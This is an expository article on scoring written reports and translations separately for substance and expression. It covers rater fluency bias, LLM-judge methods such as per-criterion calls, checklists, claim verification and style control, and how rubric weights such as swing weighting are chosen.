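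This doesn't make polish a bad sign. *LLM assisted writing deserves empirical evaluation* (2026) analysed 69,209 health informatics papers and concludes that AI-assisted writing is not simply a marker of lower-quality work. AI reduces the differences between applicants under some conditions but makes differences in skill clearer under others, according to *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, an Empiricrafting podcast episode about a paper by Bo Cowgill.

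The ease of producing fluent prose is only an indirect reason to lower the weight on fluency. An evaluator may give fluency weight because readers value it, or because it is a sign of qualities that are hard to check. When fluent prose is easy to produce, fluency becomes a less reliable sign of those qualities, but readers may value it as much as before. And if every candidate scores 9 for fluency, its weight cannot change the ranking, because it adds the same amount to every composite.

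### Bias in the other scores

If raters already give fluent texts too much credit for substance, a lower weight on expression looks like a natural correction. It is at best a partial one. In the simple model used earlier, a rater moves each substance score a fraction h of the way towards the fluency score. If fluency is the only measure of expression and has weight e, its total influence on the composite is

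e + h(1 − e).

With h at 0.2 and a weight of 0.2, fluency has a total influence of 0.36. Reducing its weight to zero still leaves an influence of 0.2.

A negative weight on fluency could cancel the bias. When h is 0.2, a weight of 1.25 on substance and −0.25 on fluency recovers the unbiased substance score exactly. But the evaluator would have to know h, which probably varies between raters and between texts, and overestimating h would penalize good writing.

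A lower weight for fluency makes sense as a small adjustment. An evaluator who wants fluency to have a total influence of 0.3, and who happens to know that h is 0.1, should give it a weight of about 0.22. When the bias is large, the substance scores themselves need correcting.

In *Mind the Gap*, Conroy and Dang (2008) found what looks like a fluency bias in the content scores from NIST's summarisation contests. In 2007, 15 systems ended their summaries with a complete sentence and 17 with a fragment. Assessors gave the first group an average of 2.79 out of 5 for content and the second 2.46, although they were told to consider language only where it obscured information. An automatic measure of how many word sequences a summary shared with human-written ones showed no significant difference between the groups.

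Changing the weight on grammar would not restore the lost third of a point, because the assessors took it off the content score. But some of that loss may have been deserved, since the systems that cut off their last sentence may have had other weaknesses that the automatic measure missed.

### The case for expression

Correct information is useless to a reader who cannot follow it. Even when a text is readable, people seem to care about more than its content. In 2006, NIST asked its assessors for an overall "gut" reaction to each summary, as well as separate scores for content and language. Conroy and Dang then tried to predict the overall scores. The best single measure of word overlap had a correlation of 0.893 with those scores. The best combination, which included the assessors' scores for grammar and focus, reached 0.946. Among the automatic systems alone, the correlation rose from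 0.854 to 0.894.

These results support giving expression some weight, but not necessarily a large one. Word overlap is a crude measure of content, so the language scores may have made up for some of its failures. Focus, or whether the sentences belong together, is also partly a matter of substance. Conroy and Dang report that content largely determined the overall judgement, although very good readability sometimes raised the score of a less informative summary.

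Expression may also vary more among AI-written texts than their correct grammar suggests. *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (Anand, Singh and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual style as polished and highly regular, which doesn't necessarily make it easy to read. *More Versus Better* (Gartenberg, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) used a detection program to estimate how much AI writing was in abstracts submitted to the journal *Organization Science*. The table covers first submissions after the release of ChatGPT. It gives reading ease, which depends on sentence and word length, in standard deviations from the average.

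| Estimated AI writing | Reading ease | Rejected without review | Invited to revise |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 0–15% | 0.04 | 43.7% | 11.9% |
| 15–30% | −0.33 | 38.9% | 13.1% |
| 30–70% | −0.61 | 56.8% | 5.6% |
| Over 70% | −1.27 | 69.6% | 3.2% |

The AI prose was more direct, with fewer passive verbs and less hedging, but it had more jargon, longer words and more abstract nouns. The prose does not explain most of the rejections. An increase of one standard deviation in reading ease was associated with a first-stage rejection rate only two or three percentage points lower, while an increase in the AI score from zero to one was associated with a rate about 19 to 30 points higher, depending on the controls used.

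When Gartenberg and colleagues compared papers by the same author, the effect of AI writing was no longer significant, while the effect of readability remained. Heavy AI use may therefore be more common among authors whose papers editors would reject anyway. Readability seems to have a modest value of its own, unless authors write their better papers more clearly.

Reading-ease formulas are also poor guides to what specialists want. Among the human-written preprints that Kusumegi and colleagues studied, those with harder prose tended to be more successful.

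### Accuracy and naturalness in translation

The weights matter most when improving the substance makes the expression worse. Translation shows this clearly because each translation has to convey a fixed source. *You Cannot Feed Two Birds with One Score* (Flamich, Vilar and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the German sentence "Meine Lehrerin ist nett". "My teacher is nice" sounds natural but omits that the teacher is a woman, while "My female teacher is nice" includes this but sounds odd.

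*Simpson's Paradox and the Accuracy-Fluency Tradeoff in Translation* (Lim, Vylomova and colleagues, 2024) compares three German versions of "I issued you a refund of the book". The ratings are out of 25 and are based on the errors that human raters marked.

| Translation | Accuracy | Fluency |
|---|---:|---:|
| Ich gab Ihnen eine Rückerstattung des Buches. | 23.0 | 25.0 |
| Ich habe Ihnen eine Rückerstattung des Buches ausgestellt. | 24.3 | 24.7 |
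| Ich stellte Ihnen eine Rückerstattung des Buches aus. | 25.0 | 23.0 |

The version with "gab" ("gave") is natural but less exact than those with forms of "ausstellen" ("issue"). The version with "stellte … aus" is exact, but its tense is typically used in formal writing. In a weighted sum, "stellte … aus" scores highest if accuracy has more than about 71 per cent of the weight, "gab" if it has less than about 19 per cent, and "habe … ausgestellt" if it falls between the two.

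Probability theory helps to explain the conflict. For a source sentence x and a translation y, Lim and colleagues represent accuracy by p(x|y), the probability of the source given the translation, and fluency by p(y), the probability of the translation as a sentence in its own language. Bayes' rule gives

log p(y|x) = log p(x|y) + log p(y) − log p(x).

The last term is constant for a given source sentence. If a translator considers only translations that are about equally good overall, the left side is nearly constant too, so any gain in accuracy must come with a similar loss of fluency. This trade-off does not apply to bad translations, which can be made both more accurate and more fluent.

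Accuracy and fluency can still rise together across a whole dataset, because some sentences are easier to translate than others. Suppose three translations of an easy sentence score (8, 10), (9, 9) and (10, 8) for accuracy and fluency, and three translations of a hard one score (4, 6), (5, 5) and (6, 4). Within each sentence the correlation is −1, but across all six translations it is 0.71, an example of Simpson's paradox.

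Lim and colleagues found the same pattern in human ratings of machine translations. Accuracy and fluency were negatively correlated for most source sentences, but across the whole dataset they had a positive correlation of 0.39. In a second dataset, of translations by learners, the overall correlation was close to zero. More than 60 per cent of those sentences had full marks on each quality, which left little variation to measure.

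Flamich and colleagues study the conflict in whole systems instead of single sentences. They call a system perfectly natural if nobody can reliably tell its translations, taken together, from text originally written in the target language. A system that ignored the source and printed random newspaper sentences could meet that standard while being useless for translation. They then define A(N) as the highest accuracy any system can reach with naturalness of at least N. Raising N rules out some systems and adds none, so the highest possible accuracy can only fall or stay the same.

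That step alone does not prove a conflict, because the curve could be flat. Flamich and colleagues add that perfectly accurate translations would almost never match the overall pattern of text originally written in the target language, so perfect accuracy and perfect naturalness almost never occur together. For common ways of measuring the mismatch, they also prove that the curve bends downwards, so each further equal gain in naturalness reduces accuracy by at least as much as the last.

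Their data from a 2024 translation contest fit this account. Accuracy and fluency rose together among the weaker systems, but among the best, a higher score on one tended to go with a lower score on the other. Unbabel had clearly tuned its system to an automatic measure of accuracy. The system did well on accuracy but lost fluency, and human raters preferred other systems.

A positive correlation across many questions or systems therefore does not prove that the weights are unimportant. A developer choosing among several good drafts of one report may face the same kind of choice as the translator of the refund sentence. The conflict is probably milder for reports, because a writer has more freedom than a translator to move an awkward qualification into a separate sentence. It may return when a strict word limit forces the writer to choose between an exact statement and a readable one.

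### Which documents need which balance

The right balance depends on what a document is for, and readers' complaints seem to depend on that too. In *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text*, Shaib, Chakrabarty and colleagues (2025) asked three professional copy-editors to mark faults in news articles and short answers to search queries, and to say whether each text as a whole was "slop", meaning generic, low-quality writing that seems to come from AI. Factual errors and poor structure best predicted whether the editors called an answer slop. For news, the significant predictors were incoherence, an unsuitable tone, thin or irrelevant content, and bias.

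The editors barely agreed on which texts were slop, so this is weak evidence for any exact set of weights. The answers were also much shorter than the articles, about 55 words compared with 871, which left less room for padding. Factual errors may be missing from the news predictors because they were hard to spot, not because the editors considered them harmless.

Substance should clearly outweigh expression when people will act on a text and cannot easily check it. This applies to most research reports, factual answers, medical summaries and legal documents. Flamich and colleagues likewise expect scientific and legal translations to favour accuracy. Expression can count for even less in a draft that an editor will rewrite, as long as the editor can understand it.

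News articles and public guidance need a more even balance between substance and fluency, since people may stop reading a dull article or misread a confusing instruction. Teaching materials also need clear expression, because a learner who cannot follow an explanation gains little from its accuracy. But learners have trouble noticing false statements, so the extra weight for clarity should not reduce the weight for accuracy.

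In fiction and speeches, audiences care partly about how things are said, so expression may deserve as much weight as content or more. Lim and colleagues suggest that fluency may also take priority when translating informal conversation.

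## Scoring substance and expression separately

Weights have their intended effect only if the substance scores measure substance. Suppose a rater raises each substance score by half the amount that the report's fluency score exceeds 7, or lowers it by half the shortfall. In the earlier example, Report A's fluency score of 10 would add 1.5 points to each of its substance scores, while Report B's fluency score of 5 would subtract 1 point from each of its substance scores.

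| Dimension | A, unbiased | A, biased | B, unbiased | B, biased |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Accuracy | 4 | 5.5 | 9 | 8 |
| Coverage | 7 | 8.5 | 7 | 6 |
| Reasoning | 6 | 7.5 | 7 | 6 |
| Average | 5.67 | 7.17 | 7.67 | 6.67 |

A now leads on substance as well as expression, so it wins whatever weight expression gets. If accuracy had half of the weight within substance, and coverage and reasoning a quarter each, B would lead on substance again, by 7.00 to 6.75. But B would then win overall only if expression had less than about 6 per cent of the total weight.

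An evaluator can check for this kind of contamination by deliberately damaging one quality of a text and seeing which scores change. Bad grammar should lower the fluency score but not the accuracy score, as long as the meaning is still clear. In 2024, *Are LLM-based Evaluators Confusing NLG Quality Criteria?* reported this test with 18 kinds of damage, each aimed at a particular quality. The researchers first organized the overlapping definitions in use into a clearer system of 11 qualities, so that vague definitions would not cause the confusion. The language models they tested still confused the criteria. Newer models have since replaced them, but the test would work on any of the methods below.

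### One criterion at a time

A judge that scores every criterion in one reply can adjust each score to fit the others. The simplest precaution is to ask about one criterion per call. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) describes an open-source tool that does this by default. The judge receives the text, a single criterion and an instruction to ignore the text's overall quality. It replies that the criterion is met, unmet or impossible to assess, and briefly explains why, citing the text. For graded criteria, it picks a level from a list.

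The main drawback is that the judge must reread the whole text for every criterion. Rao and Callison-Burch used two judges to score three research systems on 65 questions with 931 criteria, which took 5,586 calls and cost $130. Each call cost about 4 cents with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.7 cents with Gemini 3 Flash.

They also built CHARM-100, a set of 100 chatbot conversations in which the qualities often conflict. Some answers sound natural but are wrong, and some are correct but robotic, so a judge that relied on one overall impression should do badly. Gemini 3 Flash matched the reference label for factual accuracy in 87 per cent of cases, compared with the 72 per cent it would have scored by calling every answer accurate. On the four graded criteria, which included naturalness, it matched the exact level only 38 to 58 per cent of the time but came within one level 85 to 93 per cent of the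 time.

These results are encouraging, but they do not show how much the separate calls contributed. Rao and Callison-Burch varied the order of the options, the number of worked examples and the number of judges, but did not compare separate calls with a single call covering all six criteria. In addition, a language model wrote both the conversations and the reference labels.

Liao, Nadeem and colleagues give a better reason for separate calls in *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (2026). They asked model judges whether chatbot replies broke rules from OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's published rules for how its models should behave. The judges checked some rules one at a time and also as part of a larger set. A judge is inconsistent if it finds that a reply breaks one rule but finds no violation when it checks the reply against a set that includes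 that rule.

In one case, a chatbot told a parent that melatonin is generally safe for a 10-year-old and suggested trying it for a few weeks. Claude Haiku 5.5 flagged this as a violation of the rule against regulated advice when it checked that rule alone, but not when it checked all 57 rules together. Nearly all the inconsistencies were in this lenient direction, and they became more common for every model as the set of rules grew. Structured reasoning prompts did not reliably reduce the inconsistencies, but training a judge for the task and writing clearer rules did.

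Liao and colleagues tested rules of conduct, and the judges gave one verdict for the whole set, whereas a writing rubric usually has a score for each criterion. The stricter verdict also isn't necessarily right, because a judge that sees a single rule may find violations too readily. Still, if the same effect occurs with rubrics, a judge that checks a long list of accuracy items in one call will miss errors that it would catch by checking each item separately.

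Scoring each trait in a separate call does not always bring scores closer to human ones. *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* (Hong, Yao and colleagues, 2026) compared scoring methods on four collections of human-scored texts, with four language models from 2024 as judges. Combined trait scores agreed with human scores more closely than a single overall score did in 11 of the 16 pairings of collection and model, and less closely in the other 5. When GPT-4o-mini judged summaries, agreement fell from 0.33 with a single overall score to 0.09 with combined trait scores, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. People had given each of those summaries one overall score, so the trait scores may have been reasonable and the way of combining them poor.

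Scoring accuracy in a separate query doesn't ensure that the judge ignores the prose. In Wu and Aji's follow-up experiment, GPT-4 judged accuracy this way and still marked answers down for being ungrammatical.

### Yes-or-no items

A judge's general impression of a report can easily move a score on a scale from 1 to 10, but it has less effect on the answer to a narrow question, such as whether the report gives the correct contract price. If the accuracy scores in the example came from checking ten facts, and Report A got four right and Report B got nine, fluency could raise A's score only if it led the judge to mark a wrong fact as right.

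Yes-or-no items still require judgement, however. Rao and Callison-Burch used 931 yes-or-no criteria to score research systems, yet their two judges disagreed on 21.5 per cent of the verdicts. In three quarters of those disagreements, Gemini 3 Flash accepted what Claude Sonnet 4.5 rejected. OpenAI's research system scored 0.77 with Gemini and 0.62 with Claude. The judges disagreed more often, on 27.9 per cent of verdicts, when the criteria called for critical analysis, where a confident tone seems most likely to help.

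Some qualities also come in degrees. In another of their tests, Gemini 3 Flash graded students' chemistry answers against 27 yes-or-no items. It matched the human graders on 78 per cent of decisions, or 81 per cent when given five graded examples. But in a separate run, it matched them on only 5 of 32 answers for an item about whether a student had partially explained a relationship. It tended to credit partial explanations that the graders had not accepted.

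In Hong and colleagues' comparison, a checklist method agreed with people better than a single overall score did in 9 of the 16 pairings. On essays by learners of English, the checklist did worse with all four models.

Han, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested finer criteria on long research reports in *DEER*, which has 50 report-writing tasks and a rubric of 101 items, each scored from 1 to 10 by a model judge. The rubric separates coverage items, which concern whether the required parts are present and complete, from quality items, which concern how well the report carries them out. For example, a report that discusses the limits of its evidence only superficially might earn a high coverage score but deserve a low quality score.

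This distinction is useful, but it differs from the one between substance and expression. The quality of an argument is part of its substance, so an evaluator who counted all the quality items as expression would give good reasoning too little weight.

Han and colleagues added the parts of their method one at a time and compared five model judges with expert ratings of 45 reports. In the table, correlation and agreement on the better report compare the models with the experts, while consistency compares the models with each other. All three have a maximum of 1.

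| What guided the judge | Correlation | Agreement on better report | Consistency |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Overall impression only | 0.63 | 0.68 | 0.46 |
| Broad dimensions added | 0.66 | 0.77 | 0.32 |
| 101 items added | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.33 |
| Expert guidance added | 0.73 | 0.84 | 0.55 |

Adding expert guidance improved the judges' agreement with the experts, but moving from broad dimensions to 101 items did not. For each task, a specialist had listed statements about what a good report should contain, which a judge could check against the text. The judges seem to have been limited more by their knowledge of the subject than by the lack of a detailed rubric. This kind of guidance is expensive because a specialist has to write it for every new question and another has to review it.

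### A quotation for each score

Another precaution is to make the judge support each score with a passage from the text. Hong and colleagues do this in their method, RULERS. A language model first turns the rubric into a checklist, with rules for the evidence each item needs, and the system applies the same checklist to every text. The judge marks each item 0 if the feature is absent, 1 if it is partly present and 2 if it is clearly present, and cites supporting passages. Where possible, a program checks that the evidence follows the rules.

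For a trait with n items and marks d₁ to dₙ, the score before rescaling is

(d₁ + d₂ + … + dₙ) / 2n.

Marks of 2, 1, 2 and 0 therefore give 5/8, or 0.625. Finally, a statistical model fitted to 200 human-scored texts converts the trait scores into a final score on the human scale. This step, called calibration, corrects for a judge that is generally stricter or more generous than people.

RULERS agreed with human scores better than the four other methods in 14 of the 16 pairings. The table shows its agreement with human scores when GPT-4o-mini is the judge, with and without the required evidence. It also shows a single overall score before and after calibration, since calibration alone accounts for some of the improvement.

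| Texts | Overall score | Overall score, calibrated | RULERS without evidence | RULERS |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Essays based on sources | 0.46 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.71 |
| Summaries | 0.33 | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.40 |
| Essays by learners of English | 0.24 | 0.34 | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| Descriptions of data | 0.49 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.61 |

Requiring evidence raised agreement on all four collections, by 0.02 to 0.05. The standard errors for the version without evidence are about as large, so the gain on any one collection could be chance. The rest of the method seems to matter more, at least for essays. Part of its advantage may be that calibration used several trait scores, which made it possible to estimate how much each trait counted in the human scores. The calibrated overall score had only one number as input.

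RULERS is designed to reproduce human scores, so if the human raters rewarded fluent prose, calibration would make it do the same. High agreement with those raters therefore doesn't prove that its trait scores are separate. It also needs 200 human-scored texts for each new task, though its calls use fewer tokens than scoring each trait separately.

A quotation makes a score easier to audit, since a person can check whether the passage supports it. But it proves only that the words are in the report. A judge could quote Report A's wrong price as evidence that the report gives a price. Quotations also work poorly for omissions, where there is nothing to quote, and for organisation, which depends on the whole text.

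### Fluency without truth

The instructions for each dimension can also list what the judge should ignore. Anand and colleagues used a fluency prompt that excludes relevance, factual accuracy, depth, length and formality. It clarifies that "A factually wrong sentence can still be fluent if it reads smoothly." A matching relevance prompt excludes grammar, elegance and writing quality. Both prompts allow ties, so the judge doesn't have to look for another difference between two equally fluent texts.

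Every rubric should have such instructions, since they take almost no effort to add. But they cannot settle every case, because the fluency prompt still covers coherence, and a judge could mark a text down for incoherence when the real fault is in its reasoning.

It is also hard to tell whether judges follow instructions to score substance and expression separately. Anand and colleagues compared chatbot models' ordinary text with text the same models wrote after the researchers suppressed part of their typical AI style. On five-point scales, the model judge scored the ordinary text 0.76 points higher for fluency and 0.74 points higher for relevance. One of the researchers rated a smaller sample without knowing which text was which, and scored the ordinary text 0.50 points higher for fluency but no higher for relevance. Fluency may have influenced the model's relevance scores despite the instructions.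 Or those scores may reflect real lapses, since some of the altered texts followed the requested format less closely. Twenty pairs of texts and one human rater are too few to show which explanation is right.

### Checking claims against sources

An evaluator can score factual accuracy by extracting the claims from a report and checking each against outside evidence, as DREAM does, rather than asking for an impression. DEER also checks individual claims, using a language model to extract them from the report and sort them into six types. Type A claims have their own citation, while types B and C depend on a source cited earlier in the same paragraph or a previous one. DEER does not verify types D to F, which include claims with no source that the system can identify.

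To find the source for an uncited claim, the model identifies the earlier sentences on which it depends. If C(s) is the set of citations in sentence s, and R(s) the set of earlier sentences on which s depends, the sources to check are

V(s) = C(s) ∪ the citations C(k) of every sentence k in R(s).

In Han and colleagues' solar power example, one sentence states, with a citation, that a type of solar cell has exceeded 45 per cent efficiency in laboratories. The next sentence attributes the increase to layers of different semiconductors but has no citation, so DEER checks it against the same source. A later sentence claims that the panels can withstand a Category 4 hurricane. It has no source, so it is type F and DEER does not verify it. A separate measure of how much of the report has evidence may still lower the score.

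With the settings Han and colleagues chose, the system found about 91 per cent of the claims that human annotators had marked. Its verdicts on whether a source supported a claim had an F1 score of 87, a measure out of 100 that accounts for both missed cases and false alarms. Verification cost 95 cents per thousand claims. Giving the model the full sources instead of relevant extracts raised the F1 score to 92 and the cost to $3.46. The whole DEER evaluation, including the rubric scores, costs between 50 cents and a dollar per report.

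Like the FACT score in the DREAM experiments, this check depends on the report's own sources, so a false claim can pass if a bad source supports it. DEER partly allows for this by also scoring the reliability of the references. *DeepResearchEval* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead uses an agent to search the web for evidence on each factual statement, cited or not. The agent labels each statement right, wrong or unknown, and the report's score is the share of all statements labelled right.

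The treatment of unknown statements can change a score a lot. Suppose a report has six right statements, one wrong and three unknown. Wang and colleagues would give it 60 per cent. If the unknown statements were left out, as in DREAM's formula, it would get 86 per cent. Counting them against the report seems safer when people will act on it, but this penalizes a writer who uses sources that a web search can't reach.

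Wang and colleagues applied their method to 100 reports from each of nine research systems. Manus had the highest share of correct statements, 82.3 per cent, but the lowest clarity score, 7.1 out of 10. Gemini's system did well on both facts and quality, so accurate reports don't have to be unclear. But ranking the systems only by overall quality score, which did not include the fact check, would have put Manus second to last.

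DEER's scores for checked facts and judged quality also moved in different directions when three models gained access to web search, as the table shows. The information integrity score comes from the claim check, and the other scores come from the model judge.

| Model | Analytical soundness | Format and style | Ethics | Information integrity |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen3-235B | 5.32 → 4.44 | 7.92 → 6.65 | 7.31 → 6.85 | 1.14 → 5.10 |
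| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.70 → 5.14 | 7.92 → 7.18 | 7.63 → 7.30 | 2.27 → 6.92 |
| GPT-5.2 | 6.21 → 6.05 | 8.02 → 7.94 | 7.97 → 7.95 | 2.11 → 5.57 |

Search greatly improved information integrity, no doubt partly because a model that cannot search has trouble supplying sources for DEER to check. But all three models did worse on all five dimensions scored by the model judge. Han and colleagues suggest that outside information can blur a report's focus and argument. A halo effect could also contribute, because the judge scores many items in one reply. This might help explain the lower ethics scores, since it is hard to see why search would make a report less ethical, although GPT-5.2's drop is too small to mean much.

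Claim checking covers only part of substance. It does not test whether the conclusions follow from the facts, and a report can score well by making a few safe claims and leaving out everything difficult. The prose still has some influence on the score, because a vague sentence may contain no definite claim to check.

### Rewriting in one style

If judges react to style, an evaluator can rewrite all the texts in the same style before anyone scores their content. Formatting is the easiest part to standardize because a simple program can remove it without changing a word, although a table may lose some of its meaning. *Judging the Judges* (2026) found that four of five model judges strongly preferred answers with markdown formatting, such as headings and bullet points, to plain prose with identical content. On a sample of 30 pairs, those four chose the formatted version 73 to 97 per cent of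 the time, while two human annotators chose it 57 per cent of the time on average.

Standardizing the sentences takes another language model, and the benefits are mixed. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) studied how model judges favour their own answers. Rewriting the answers in a different style reduced the measured bias from 18.7 to 7.2 per cent for a small Llama model, and from 8.4 to 5.9 per cent for a small Qwen model. Some of the bias remained, perhaps because the judges also favoured the content of their own answers.

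*RealMath-Eval* found much less benefit in grading students' mathematics. The researchers took 72 solutions that the judge had mismarked by at least two points and rewrote them in a standard format, keeping the logic. The judge was still wrong by at least two points on 64 of them and gave the correct mark on only two. Its errors evidently came mainly from trouble following how students reason, rather than from untidy presentation.

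The rewriting model may also change the content. It might correct a wrong figure, drop a qualification or settle on one meaning of an ambiguous sentence, and the judge would then be scoring a different report. *Same Facts, Different Remedy* (2026) includes a way to measure this. The study examines AI decisions on 500 complaints, each in 36 versions that differ in how the complaint is expressed. A language model rewrites every version in a plain, polite style, with instructions to preserve each fact and the writer's certainty about it. In another condition, the model produces three rewrites, in plain, business and everyday styles, and the researchers average the decisions so that the result doesn't depend on one style.

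To check that rewriting preserves the facts, the researchers also make two altered versions of each of 200 complaints, one with a stronger case and one with a weaker case. They measure the gap between the decisions on the two versions before and after rewriting, then divide the second gap by the first. If stronger facts raised the decision by 1 point on average before rewriting and by only 0.7 after, the decisions have kept 70 per cent of their sensitivity to facts. Without this check, a rewrite that made every complaint sound the same by removing the important details would look like a complete success.

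An evaluator who uses this method for a composite should keep both versions of each report, to score substance on the rewritten version and expression on the original.

### Adjusting for style statistically

With enough judgements, an evaluator can estimate the effect of style from the data without changing the texts. The best-known example is from Chatbot Arena, where people compare answers from two anonymous chatbots and vote for the better one. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, 2024) introduced style control, partly to explain why GPT-4o-mini ranked so high and Claude so low. It adjusted the ranking for answer length and markdown use, and the order of the chatbots changed.

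Like the Elo formula, the usual ranking model predicts votes from the difference between two chatbots' strengths, written β. Style control adds the difference in measured style. In outline, the probability that chatbot A's answer beats chatbot B's is

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−[β_A − β_B + γ(z_A − z_B)])).

Here z is a feature of the answer, such as its length, and γ is that feature's effect on the vote. If there are several features, each has its own γ. Fitting the model to many votes estimates the chatbots' strengths and the style effects together, so the adjusted ranking compares them as if their answers had the same style.

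The adjustment needs no extra calls to a judge, but it accounts only for measured features. *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (Chen, Chiang and Li, 2025) later added emoji count and the answer's emotional tone. Neither version would remove the effect of an authoritative tone or elegant sentences. The votes also express an overall preference, so the adjusted ranking does not measure accuracy.

A harder problem is that style may be correlated with real quality. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that positive answers may simply be better, which observational data like theirs cannot rule out. Suppose that, across many reports, true substance rises by 0.3 points on average with each extra point of fluency, and biased raters add another 0.5. A regression would find a combined effect of 0.8. If the evaluator used that figure to adjust every report to a fluency of 7, Report A's biased substance score would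 fall from 7.17 to 4.77 and Report B's would rise from 6.67 to 8.27. B's true lead of 2 points would become 3.5, and good writers in general would lose credit for substance they had earned.

To estimate the bias alone, the evaluator needs texts with the same content in different styles. *Style Wins, Substance Loses* (2026) builds such a collection for scientific ideas by changing only how each idea is presented. It also tries a correction that does not use regression, in which a separate module describes a text's style to the judge and adds guidance on avoiding bias. This correction still depends on the judge following the guidance.

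### Faults that belong to both sides

When one judge scores only substance and another scores only expression, both can miss the same fault. Suppose Report B states that "the supplier told the manufacturer that it would have to pay for delivery". "It" could refer to either company. A claim checker will probably pick one meaning and, if that meaning is correct, mark the claim as true. A fluency judge will find the sentence grammatical and smooth. Neither judge takes off any points, but the manager may sign the contract with the wrong idea of who pays.

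CHARM-100 includes two other faults of this kind. One is misleading framing, in which the statements are all true but together suggest a false conclusion. Rao and Callison-Burch count it as a factual failure, but a system that checks claims one by one would pass each statement. The other is a long introduction that makes useful content hard to find. Coverage should still be high because the content is there, and each sentence may be fluent.

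Deducting points for such a fault under both substance and expression penalizes one mistake twice. A better solution is a separate item for whether a careful reader could come away with a false belief, counted as substance because a false belief can do harm. To score that item, the judge has to read the whole report in its original wording, so the quality of the prose may again influence the score.

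## Choosing the weights

A weight in a weighted sum is an exchange rate between points on two scales. A weight of 0.4 on accuracy converts each accuracy point into 0.4 points of the total score. It doesn't mean that accuracy makes up 40 per cent of quality, though people tend to read it that way.

A weight therefore means little until the scales are fixed. Suppose an evaluator switches fluency from a 10-point scale to a 100-point scale and keeps the other criteria on 10-point scales, without adjusting the weights. Report A's perfect fluency now adds 10 points to its composite instead of 1, even though the evaluator did not intend to make fluency count ten times as much.

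### Asking about swings

Swing weighting takes each dimension's scale into account. The evaluator writes down the worst and best scores that a report is likely to get on each dimension, then imagines a report with the worst score on all of them. The single move from worst to best, or swing, that would improve this report most gets 100 points, and the other swings get points in proportion to how much they would improve it. Dividing a swing's points by the length of its range gives the value of one scale point on that dimension. Dividing each of those values by their total gives weights that add up to 1.

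The manager who is choosing a supplier might answer like this.

| Dimension | Likely range | Value of full swing | Value per scale point | Weight |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Accuracy | 4 to 9 | 100 | 20 | 0.4 |
| Coverage | 5 to 9 | 40 | 10 | 0.2 |
| Reasoning | 5 to 9 | 40 | 10 | 0.2 |
| Organisation | 5 to 9 | 20 | 5 | 0.1 |
| Fluency | 5 to 10 | 25 | 5 | 0.1 |

With these weights, Report B scores 7.5 and Report A scores 6.1. The manager can also check the answers by looking at the tradeoffs they imply. If gaining four points of fluency doesn't seem worth losing one point of accuracy, the swing for fluency is too high.

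The manager's answers depend heavily on the likely range of scores. Suppose the next batch of reports comes from a careful research team, so that accuracy runs only from 8 to 9 while fluency still runs from 5 to 10. At the same values per point, the accuracy swing is now worth 20 and the fluency swing 25. The manager would correctly say that fluency matters more in this batch, but the values per point haven't changed, so the weights should stay the same. If an evaluator gave fluency the larger weight because of that answer, a fluent report with a wrong price in it would score too high.

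The method gives every point on a scale the same value, but moving accuracy from 4 to 5 may help the manager much less than moving it from 8 to 9. The manager's answers are also rough judgements, and another manager might give different ones.

### Points that experts assign

Many rubrics use a shorter route, in which an expert or a committee simply assigns points. Legal examinations are a good source of examples because they have to publish what they reward. Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad*, entered three language models for the exam that qualifies members of Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which hears disputes over public contracts. Candidates write a judgment, and the official documents divide 100 points among eight criteria:

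- use of the right legal provisions, 30
- analysis of the facts, 30
- construction of the judgment, 20
- a ruling that is complete, enforceable and justified, 10
- legal language, 5
- vocabulary, 2
- clarity and conciseness, 2
- general style, 1

Wording and style together get 10 points. The construction of the judgment is harder to classify. Counting it as expression, because it concerns organisation, would bring the total for expression to 30 points. But the lack of a proper statement of reasons is arguably a flaw in the judgment itself, not just in its arrangement.

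German law exams give form even less weight. In *BenGER*, Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues (2026) tested 12 language models on cases that must be solved in four steps: naming the rule, defining its terms, applying them to the facts and stating the result. Their rubric gives 90 of its 100 points to seven dimensions that follow those steps, including 20 for a correct result and 15 each for knowledge of the law and for applying it to the facts. Organisation gets 5 points, terminology 3 and formal correctness 2. The researchers also instructed the model judge to give no credit for legal buzzwords that the answer does not define or apply, since fluent writing can hide a missing step.

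To score research reports, experts often write separate criteria for each question. *DRACO* (2026), a set of 100 research tasks drawn from requests to the search company Perplexity, has an average of 39 criteria per task, each with its own weight. About 52 per cent of the criteria concern factual accuracy, 22 per cent breadth and depth of analysis, 12 per cent citations and 14 per cent presentation.

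The table compares these rubrics with the school essay rubric described earlier. It counts organisation as expression throughout. The figures for *DRACO* are shares of the number of criteria, because the weights differ from task to task.

| Rubric | Type of text | Substance | Expression |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Nagl and colleagues | German law exam answers | 90% | 10% |
| *DRACO* | Research reports | 86% | 14% |
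| Karp and colleagues | Polish procurement judgments | 70% | 30% |
| *When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays* | School essays | 40% | 60% |

The order is as expected, given the purposes of the texts. That doesn't show that any of the weights is right, and the weights don't determine how well the scores measure substance. Karp and colleagues asked GPT-4o to act as examiner using the Polish point scheme, and its marks often differed from those of the official committee, which used the same criteria.

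When experts write criteria one at a time, the share for expression depends on how many criteria about clarity they happen to write and how much each is worth. Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ResearchRubrics*, had experts give each criterion a weight from −5 to +5. A weight of 4 or 5, positive or negative, marks a criterion as mandatory, and anything smaller is optional. Negative weights penalize faults such as false statements, irrelevance and verbosity. A judge marks each criterion as satisfied (1), partly satisfied (0.5) or not satisfied (0), and the score is

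S = (sum of weight × mark over all criteria) / (sum of the positive weights).

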